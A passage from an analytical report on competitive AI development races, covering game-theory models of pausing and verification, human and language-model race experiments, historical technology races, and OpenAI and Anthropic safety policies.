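| 4 periods | below 6.9% | 6.9% to 30.1% | above 30.1% |
| 2 periods | below 8.7% | 8.7% to 17.4% | above 17.4% |
| 1.25 periods | below 10.9% | 10.9% to 12.6% | above 12.6% |
| 0.5 periods | below 7.9% | never | above 7.9% |

When trust is low, even two rational firms race until catastrophe. At medium trust, they will stop if both expect to stop on a known date, but neither will stop first, so an endless race is also possible. At high trust, a firm may gain by stopping first in the hope that its rival will follow, which makes an endless race unlikely but still possible. With a delay of two periods and a 50% chance that the rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

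Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make it harder for both firms to stop, unless the news arrives very quickly. Suppose a firm thinks there is a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes four periods to arrive, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes two, they can't, because the wait is short enough that each is tempted to keep going past the date until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If both do this, neither stops. Once the delay falls below about 0.6 periods, a firm is better off stopping first because a rational rival would follow so quickly.

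An inspection scheme that shortened the delay only a little could therefore undermine an agreed stopping date. The trust levels in the table are low because racing is almost suicidal in the example, so they can't be used to estimate how much trust real companies would need.

The model also assumes that all danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider the opposite case, in which a powerful technology leaves a permanent risk of collapse. A firm should then stop only when the gain from advancing is no greater than

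yearly rise in the hazard rate / (discount rate + hazard rate).

Suppose the discount rate is 10% a year and the hazard rate is 20% and rising by three percentage points a year. The firm stops once the gain falls to 10%. If the hazard rate were 50% and rising at the same pace, the firm would continue until the gain fell to 5%. People who already live with a severe danger have less of a future to protect, so they may accept more additional risk. A more frightening technology may therefore make competitors less careful, contrary to the usual hope.

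### Companies that can slow down and speed up again

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, so stopping alone is a large gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) lets each of two firms choose any speed between 0 and 1 and change it at any time.

Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as current safety methods can handle both firms' AIs. Once they can't, the hazard rate depends on how far the more capable AI is ahead of safety. Pacing means advancing at speed g, so that capability and safety stay level.

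A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profit grow at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed makes it shrink at rate β. If two tied firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β until catastrophe. If they pace, it grows at g(α − β) without any danger. Pacing costs each of them the difference in growth, so they do better pacing together than racing together when the effective hazard is at least

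(1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing as bad as the actual, changing rate does. The condition is an effective hazard of at least 10% per period when g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3.

This shows what the firms would prefer if they could choose together, but it doesn't make pacing an equilibrium. A tied firm that slows down alone falls behind without becoming safer, because its rival's AI moves away from the safety threshold just as fast as before. Whether slowing down makes sense depends on how the rival responds.

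Fudenberg and Koh find strategies that can support pacing. A firm that is behind advances at full speed while the leader waits at the safety threshold. Once the firm catches up, both advance at speed g. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safe future. If the rival would keep racing after catching up, the leader would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. In one example, a leader facing such a rival gets a payoff of 0.340 from waiting and 0.345 from racing immediately.

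When the danger is great enough, even a brief period of safety is worthwhile. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α in profit growth, or 25% per period in the example. It loses more than the 10% from slowing down together, because its rival's progress no longer slows as well. If the effective hazard is above 25%, however, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. This produces three regimes, shown here with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3:

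| Speed of safety work, g | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | effective hazard below 16% | 16% to 40% | above 40% |
| 0.5 | below 10% | 10% to 25% | above 25% |
| 0.8 | below 4% | 4% to 10% | above 10% |

The middle regime resembles a trust dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that a different game moves through the same three regimes as the risk of disaster rises. Better safety work makes pacing easier because a company that waits for it gives up less growth. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could tempt states to use a technology that was still dangerous. But companies in this model have less reason to do that because safety keeps improving and they can advance along with it.

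The name "only pacing" slightly overstates how cautious the leader is in the last regime. A leader already past the safety threshold may race a little longer before it pauses. If safety is very far behind, it may never pause, because waiting would give up too much and leave it exposed to the danger for too long.

Cooperation isn't always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the firms are patient enough and the hazard is in the middle range, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each lets the other go ahead for a while because its own turn will come. An agreement could therefore serve both companies well and be too dangerous for everyone else.

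### How long companies can hide their progress

Firms keep pacing because each threatens to race if the other breaks the agreement, but a firm can respond only to a breach it knows about. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm keeps a new model secret for a fixed time before deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement can then advance at full speed during this lag, and its rival is already well behind when it finds out.

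If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with the shortest lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can last however long the lag is. Between the cutoffs, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. The table applies their formulas to the example with g = 0.5, a discount rate of 30% per period and a constant hazard beyond the safety threshold.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
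|---|---|
| 10% | no lag at all |
| 12% | 0.7 periods |
| 15% | 1.8 periods |
| 20% | 4.6 periods |
| 25% | any lag |

Racing is also an equilibrium in every row, so a short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, follow their internal research. A company might welcome this out of self-interest, because its openness makes it safer for its rival to slow down.

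Shorter lags only help in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whereas faster news could do harm in *Racing to Ruin*. The results differ because of what the firms know about each other and how they can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can never restart after stopping, so if it doubts its rival, it may refuse to stop until it has checked. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms are known to be rational, and one that discovers cheating can speed up again. An agreement between real rivals would probably have some of both problems, which is a reason to make pauses easy to reverse and to start inspections before a pause.

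Growth in computing power also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause in AI development between two countries, one of which might advance in secret. The world keeps making chips during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the point where the others stopped. If computing power doubled every six months and nothing else limited the work, a project that would take eight months if started when the pause began would take one month if started a year and a half later, leaving the other side less time to notice and respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last through month 18.9.

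A pause could last longer if the countries also limited their stocks of chips, or if monitoring improved as quickly as the chips did. Gan requires that neither country spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. This favours early preparation, and the think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

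Gan also finds that a follower slows down as it approaches the leader, which gives the leader less reason to worry about pausing. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the closer it gets, the less it has left to learn. A country that is six months ahead could therefore pause for more than six months before its rival caught up.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

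Fudenberg and Koh's examples show what could happen but don't estimate how large each effect would be. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three AI companies. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between research and serving customers. If they all survive the takeoff, each keeps a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Each company chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, it can't react as the takeoff unfolds.

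A company has to decide whether to accept another month of delay. The delay reduces the total hazard, but it postpones the profits and lowers the company's chance of winning the prize. The company accepts the month only if it cuts the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ measures how much arriving earlier improves the chance of winning. The term Nr is larger than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a company will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points.

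A common rule that served the companies' joint interest would require the delay even if it cut the danger by just 0.25 points. The rule would be based on all of the danger and not on the contest, since delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins. Gan compares both situations with two artificial ones, each removing one motive for racing.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Chance of catastrophe |
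|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Under a rule that also raised safety work to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. The common rule delays the end of the takeoff by 51 months. A rule that could delay it by no more than 12 months would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

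The contest's share of the added risk depends on the order in which Gan removes the two motives, as the table shows. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. Removing it second, when each company already counts all the danger it creates, cuts the risk from 33% to 5.8%. Those cuts are 91% and 39% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule, and their average is the 65% mentioned earlier. The order matters because the motives reinforce each other. A company that bears only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

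In Gan's checks, the average falls below half only when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is set at 25%, which brings it to 44%. In that case, most of the difference comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

The assumed speed of the race has much less effect on the contest's share. Gan fits κ to a race in which companies put half of their computing power into research. If κ is fitted to 25% or 75% instead, the contest still accounts for 90% to 92% of the difference when it is removed first. Because κ is fitted rather than measured, the result shows how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

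The fitted value of κ is not extreme. It gives a company one year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. But the outcome is very sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, the companies would put only 8% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would put everything except the 5% for safety into research.

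The explanation also fails when the assumed danger is low. If full speed carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, the companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind. That is reasonable, but it means that blaming the contest so heavily depends on a pessimistic view of the takeoff.

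### More companies, one careful company, or open research

In the same contest, two companies would each put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would put in 50% and face a 75% chance, while four or five would reach the 95% limit and face an 81% chance. Each additional company is another rival to take the prize from, and with more companies, each takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

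In this comparison, Gan gives every new company as much computing power as the existing ones, so the result doesn't show what would happen if more companies shared a fixed supply of chips. Gan also assumes here that adding a company creates danger only if the companies speed up. If each additional company adds danger of its own, the companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

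One company's restraint helps a little. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A smaller cut may bring no response. With three companies, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each company keeps anyway. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main example, it is worth exactly three times as much.

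A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Safety audits that don't limit speed, like those in the White House accord, leave this incentive in place. If every company had to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing companies would respond by raising research to 75%, and the risk would still be 54%.

Gan finds one way to slow the race without a speed limit. If every company immediately published its findings about capabilities and all of them worked from the same research, no company could get ahead. Each would bear the full danger of its own research along with the full benefit, since both would reach everyone equally. The companies would then choose the same slow pace as they would under a speed limit.

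This is an unusual argument for openness, because the leaks Arbel and Tokson describe usually suggest a faster race. It works only if companies publish all their research immediately, since a delay would give the publisher a head start and private research would bring back the contest. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could also read the published work. A company that expected to gain a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to keep its best discoveries secret.

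The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a common rule that would reward companies for lowering their assessed risk, rather than set a fixed research share. Companies could then agree to use safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, and could advance when there was strong evidence that it was safe. One weakness, according to the proposal, is that judgements of risk are subjective, which would make the regime more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

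### What a larger prize does

In all three models, a larger prize makes competitors less careful only if it grows relative to what they would have without winning, so making everything more valuable has no effect on the race. In Gan's model, if the prize is worth as much as the business each company keeps, the risk from racing is 49%. Tripling the prize raises the risk to 75%, and tripling it again raises it to 81%. In *Racing to Ruin*, a market that gives more customers to the leading firm raises the latest stopping time, as the example with γ showed.

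Fiercer competition has a less straightforward effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Suppose a firm gains more from its own progress and loses just as much more from its rival's. With g = 0.5, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 and β from 0.3 to 0.5 leaves the lower cutoff at 10%, because the extra gains and losses cancel out when both firms advance. Pacing is therefore still possible at a hazard of 15%. But the upper cutoff rises from 25% to 35%, so permanent racing is possible over a wider range of hazards. Secrecy also becomes more dangerous, because the longest lag at which pacing can last at a hazard of 15% falls from 1.8 periods to 1.0.

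Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models includes a decisive victory that ends the game. A firm that falls behind keeps earning something and can always race in response, and the leader can never shut it down. The losers in Gan's model also keep their businesses. These assumptions suit a contest for market share much better than one for a decisive strategic advantage.

Suppose we extend the original example so that a firm can race in secret for one period and, if it survives, win outright. With g = 0.5, a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, pacing forever is worth 5 times a firm's current profit per period. Racing in secret would be worthwhile if victory were worth more than about 6.3 times that profit, only 27% more than pacing forever. A lag of one period would have been safe without the chance of outright victory, but with it the rival's threat to race in response comes too late, since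 the race would already be over.

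## Whether competition makes people take more risk: experiments and past races

These models assume that competitors choose their best option. People in a real race may be more careful than the models predict, or much more reckless. Researchers have started to test this with small experiments in which people play AI race games for money, and earlier races for dangerous technologies show what people did when much more was at stake.

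### An AI race for two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

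Unsafe development also earned a player 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything. The chance of this setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race did not face this risk.

The rules imply the following average earnings for one player in a nine-round race:

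| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the unsafe pair does much worse, but a player who makes a single unsafe choice that the rival doesn't match still earns about 70% more than by staying safe.

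Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% versions and found no difference between them. They added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant. Willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict unsafe choices either.

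The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, although Domingos and Han warn that the association may not be causal, since every choice depends on the whole history of the race.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to make another. Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their planned comparisons had found nothing.

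Players who are behind might also choose unsafe development for a reason other than catching up. Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points each round without risk.

### What other contests add

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Older research on tournaments is more useful. According to the review in Domingos and Han, people often take more risk when it improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, and when the winner gets a larger share of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the tournament's rules and on the participants, including whether they have won or lost before.

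In a 2010 experiment by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, two players each chose between a safe and a risky option, sometimes with one already ahead. Their choices depended on the size of the lead and on whether their gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When the gambles are linked in this way, the leader can protect its lead by taking the same gamble as the follower. Two AI companies relying on the same untested training method would be in a similar position.

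Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero studied professional weightlifters, who reveal how much risk they are taking because they must announce each weight before trying to lift it. Competitors just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. They resemble the capable laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues, who is close enough to win but unlikely to do so by playing safe. However, a weightlifter who fails usually harms only their own result.

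### How careless behaviour can spread

The experiment builds on an earlier theory from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which describes a population of companies that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. Some companies always develop safely, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move.

Let s be the speed of unsafe development compared with safe development, and p the chance that a company that always ignores safety loses everything. In a short race, the final prize outweighs anything that companies earn on the way. If winnings count per unit of time, and the whole prize is worth 1 at the safe pace, the payoffs are roughly:

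- two safe companies get 1/2 each;
- two unsafe companies get s(1 − p)/2 each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything;
- an unsafe company facing a safe one gets s(1 − p), and the safe one gets almost nothing.

Companies are better off if everyone is safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

But if half the population is unsafe, the safe companies earn more on average only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and is better for the companies as a group. Between 33% and 78%, it still spreads, even though every company would do better if all were safe. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. The middle range, where competition does harm, widens with more companies, because one careless company can take the prize from the rest.

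In a very long race, what companies earn along the way matters more than the final prize, and safe development spreads more easily. In such a race, Han and colleagues would encourage some risk-taking if the danger is low. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that unsafe development also spreads less if a few companies have many more connections than the others. They suggest that regulators could change a whole industry by influencing these few companies.

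Of the experiment's three maximum risks, one falls below both thresholds, one between them and one above both, so the theory implies large differences in behaviour, but people behaved much the same at all three. When Domingos and Han adapted the model to their game, the version that fitted best assumed that players have only a weak tendency to copy successful strategies and often switch strategy at random. With that much randomness, the model explains little about why people chose as they did.

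### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reported how seven language models played the game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5.

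The models also responded differently to danger. The table compares how often some of them chose unsafe development with the human results and the prediction of the adapted evolutionary model at its standard settings.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
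| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This is closer to the theory than anything people did. It also fits the payoffs, since two unsafe players do better than two safe ones only at 10% risk.

People played in much more varied ways than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while every Claude Opus 5 game fit one of two. GPT-5.4 nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on what its rival did. In a statistical model of each group's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano.

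The effect of falling behind is hard to measure. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 33% of the time when last and 20% when leading. When told to act like an executive who enjoys risk, it chose unsafe development 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe choices put a player ahead, so leaders tend to be the players who were already taking more risks. The same problem affects comparisons between people who are ahead and people who are behind.

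Changing the prompt's description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let such a model make its decisions would therefore be setting its own risk tolerance when it wrote the prompt.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. They describe all their results as exploratory.

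### When the danger falls on everyone

In both experiments, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. It isn't obvious whether sharing the danger would make players more careful.

Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses unsafe development. Under the actual rules, the best reply in a nine-round race is to choose unsafe development eight times and safe development once. The player then narrowly loses the race but is certain to keep 16.6 points. Matching the rival in every round would tie the race and earn only 6.8 points on average, because of the risk of a setback.

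If one setback wipes out both players' earnings, letting the rival win is worth only 1.7 points, while matching the rival is still worth 6.8. A selfish player should therefore race, for the same reason as a state in David Tan's model, which gets no protection from the danger by waiting.

Han and colleagues also tried sharing the setback between the racers and found that the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. This makes sense because a loser who gets almost nothing has little to lose from a shared setback. But people might take less risk out of concern for others whom a mistake could hurt, and neither experiment measures how strong that motive is. Choices over a £2 prize are also weak evidence of how people would act if survival were at stake.

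### The Manhattan Project

Past races were dangerous, often to people who had no say in them. It is hard to tell how much of the danger came from competition, because the same projects also involved secrecy, deadlines and ignorance.

The American project to build an atomic bomb began as a race against Germany, and this led its scientists to take some risks. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. They had meant to build it outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, approved the city site without asking the university's president, because he thought the president would have to refuse.

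The physicist Edward Teller had raised a much greater danger earlier that year. He calculated that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere, and took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Scientific American). If nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released enough heat to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

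Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examined whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in a report dated August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Even when they deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen reacts, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures. The report still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

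The first nuclear test, Trinity, had taken place 13 months earlier, and it isn't clear how much of this reasoning the scientists had completed by then. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier calculations had extrapolated further from known facts. When James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the Trinity flash, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

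The usually quoted figure for the risk comes from Compton. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account in 1976, saying that there had never been such a probability because ignition was impossible. A more thorough study in 1979 also ruled out ignition.

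If Compton really did set that limit, it was very strict. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a state racing to superintelligence is 50,000 times as high. Under the decision rule, a limit of three in a million implies a C of more than 300,000, even if the winner takes all and the rival's project is completely safe. The limit is better evidence of how one scientist thought about extinction than of what a government would accept. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later found no evidence that the scientists had ever put the question to civilian leaders.

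The scientists' main problem with the ignition question was therefore that they did not know the answer, which they tried to find before they went ahead. The German threat gave them a reason to continue, but it had disappeared by the time of the test. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Trinity test took place on 16 July.

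Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the Manhattan Project to keep Germany from having the only bomb, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled General Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union.

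By the summer of 1945, the time pressure came partly from diplomacy. Groves wanted a test result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July. The project's chief weather forecaster had advised against testing on the 16th because he expected thunderstorms, and rain could have brought radioactive fallout down on nearby people. Groves went ahead after a short delay. He saw the Soviet Union as a rival, but it had no bomb and would not test one for another four years, so his deadline was the meeting rather than a Soviet test.

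### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal. Their Apollo capsule contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, along with a lot of nylon and other flammable material. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. Investigators never identified the exact source of the spark but thought it probably came from faulty wiring.

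The United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon, and President Kennedy had promised a landing before the end of the decade. The schedule probably contributed to the poor workmanship the investigators found. But competition doesn't explain why NASA failed to classify the rehearsal as hazardous. The rocket had no fuel, and NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier spacecraft without a fatal fire. Frank Borman, an astronaut who helped investigate the accident, told Congress that nobody had given serious thought to a fire on the ground, which suggests that NASA didn't knowingly accept that risk to win the race.

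NASA then stopped flying astronauts for 21 months while it redesigned the capsule. It replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds and stopped filling the cabin with pure oxygen on the launch pad. NASA still reached the Moon first, so the leader could delay for a long time to improve safety without losing the race, though NASA didn't know at the time how far behind the Soviet programme was.

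Soyuz 1 is a clearer case of a rival leading people to take more risk. By April 1967, the Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for two years, while the United States had flown ten two-man Gemini missions. Three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had all gone wrong, but Soviet officials still sent up Vladimir Komarov, who died when the parachutes failed. The officials knew about the failed tests and were under pressure to catch up, so this case is better evidence than the online experiment that falling behind encourages risk.

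### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The researchers identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died.

The Soviet Union no longer had an American rival in biological weapons. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, and both countries had joined the treaty banning them, which took effect in 1975. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their work. If they did believe this, fear of a rival helped keep the laboratory open after that rival had stopped. The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected the mistake.

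According to Alibek, an ordinary maintenance error caused the release itself. Workers removed a clogged air filter without recording it in the official log, so the next shift started the machinery without a replacement. The programme's illegality then made the accident harder to deal with. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and local doctors had to treat the first patients without knowing that the patients had inhaled weaponised anthrax.

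## What AI companies and governments have done under competition

The people who ran these earlier races rarely wrote down how much danger they would accept to stay ahead. AI companies have published rules for when they would slow down or stop, and several of those rules depend on what their rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the development of AGI would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

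Even someone who expects the winner to take all could make this promise sincerely, because W depends on who wins and OpenAI offered its help only to a project that shared its values. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, so if it distrusted all its rivals, it would never have to step aside.

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns for a related reason. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) explains that without a cap, the company might be tempted to "capture value without bound and risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". OpenAI was applying the decision rule's point about large prizes to itself.

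OpenAI gave up its profit cap when it restructured in 2025. In a letter to staff that May, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many. If Altman's explanation is accurate, OpenAI removed a safeguard because it thought a winner-take-all outcome had become less likely. But ordinary shares also make it much easier to raise money, which would have been a sufficient reason on its own.

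Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured. A mission statement is weak evidence of what happens in the laboratory. Whether OpenAI still stands by its charter's promise is better evidence, but that isn't entirely clear. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left the promise out, but OpenAI still had the old charter on its website in June.

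That April, Altman also wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". His remedy was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. This is some evidence that he does not plan to seize a decisive advantage, but it also fits the commercial interest of a company that sells AI to as many people as possible.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds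 of billions of dollars in damage.

This reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model gains little from a second, so a careless rival makes OpenAI's safeguards less useful. But if two companies' agents each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be almost 10%, and the second company's precautions would still reduce it by nearly as much as if the first company posed no risk.

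The clause requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, so two companies that both followed it couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a careful company could still weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the most careless one. OpenAI evidently expected competition to affect its precautions, but an ordinary fear of losing customers would be enough to explain the clause.

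### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced this requirement with promises that depend on the competition. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

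| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| At least one is close, and its precautions are weak or unknown | No promise to delay |

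The last row covers the case where neither promise applies, which is a close race between companies that don't trust one another. Even a clear leader would delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

Anthropic describes pausing as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning applies even if the winner doesn't take all, as long as Anthropic has a rival it considers more dangerous than itself.

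The second promise in the table supports this reading, because a company that cared only about winning wouldn't offer to wait for a careful competitor. But a single competitor that is careless, or just secretive, releases Anthropic from the promise.

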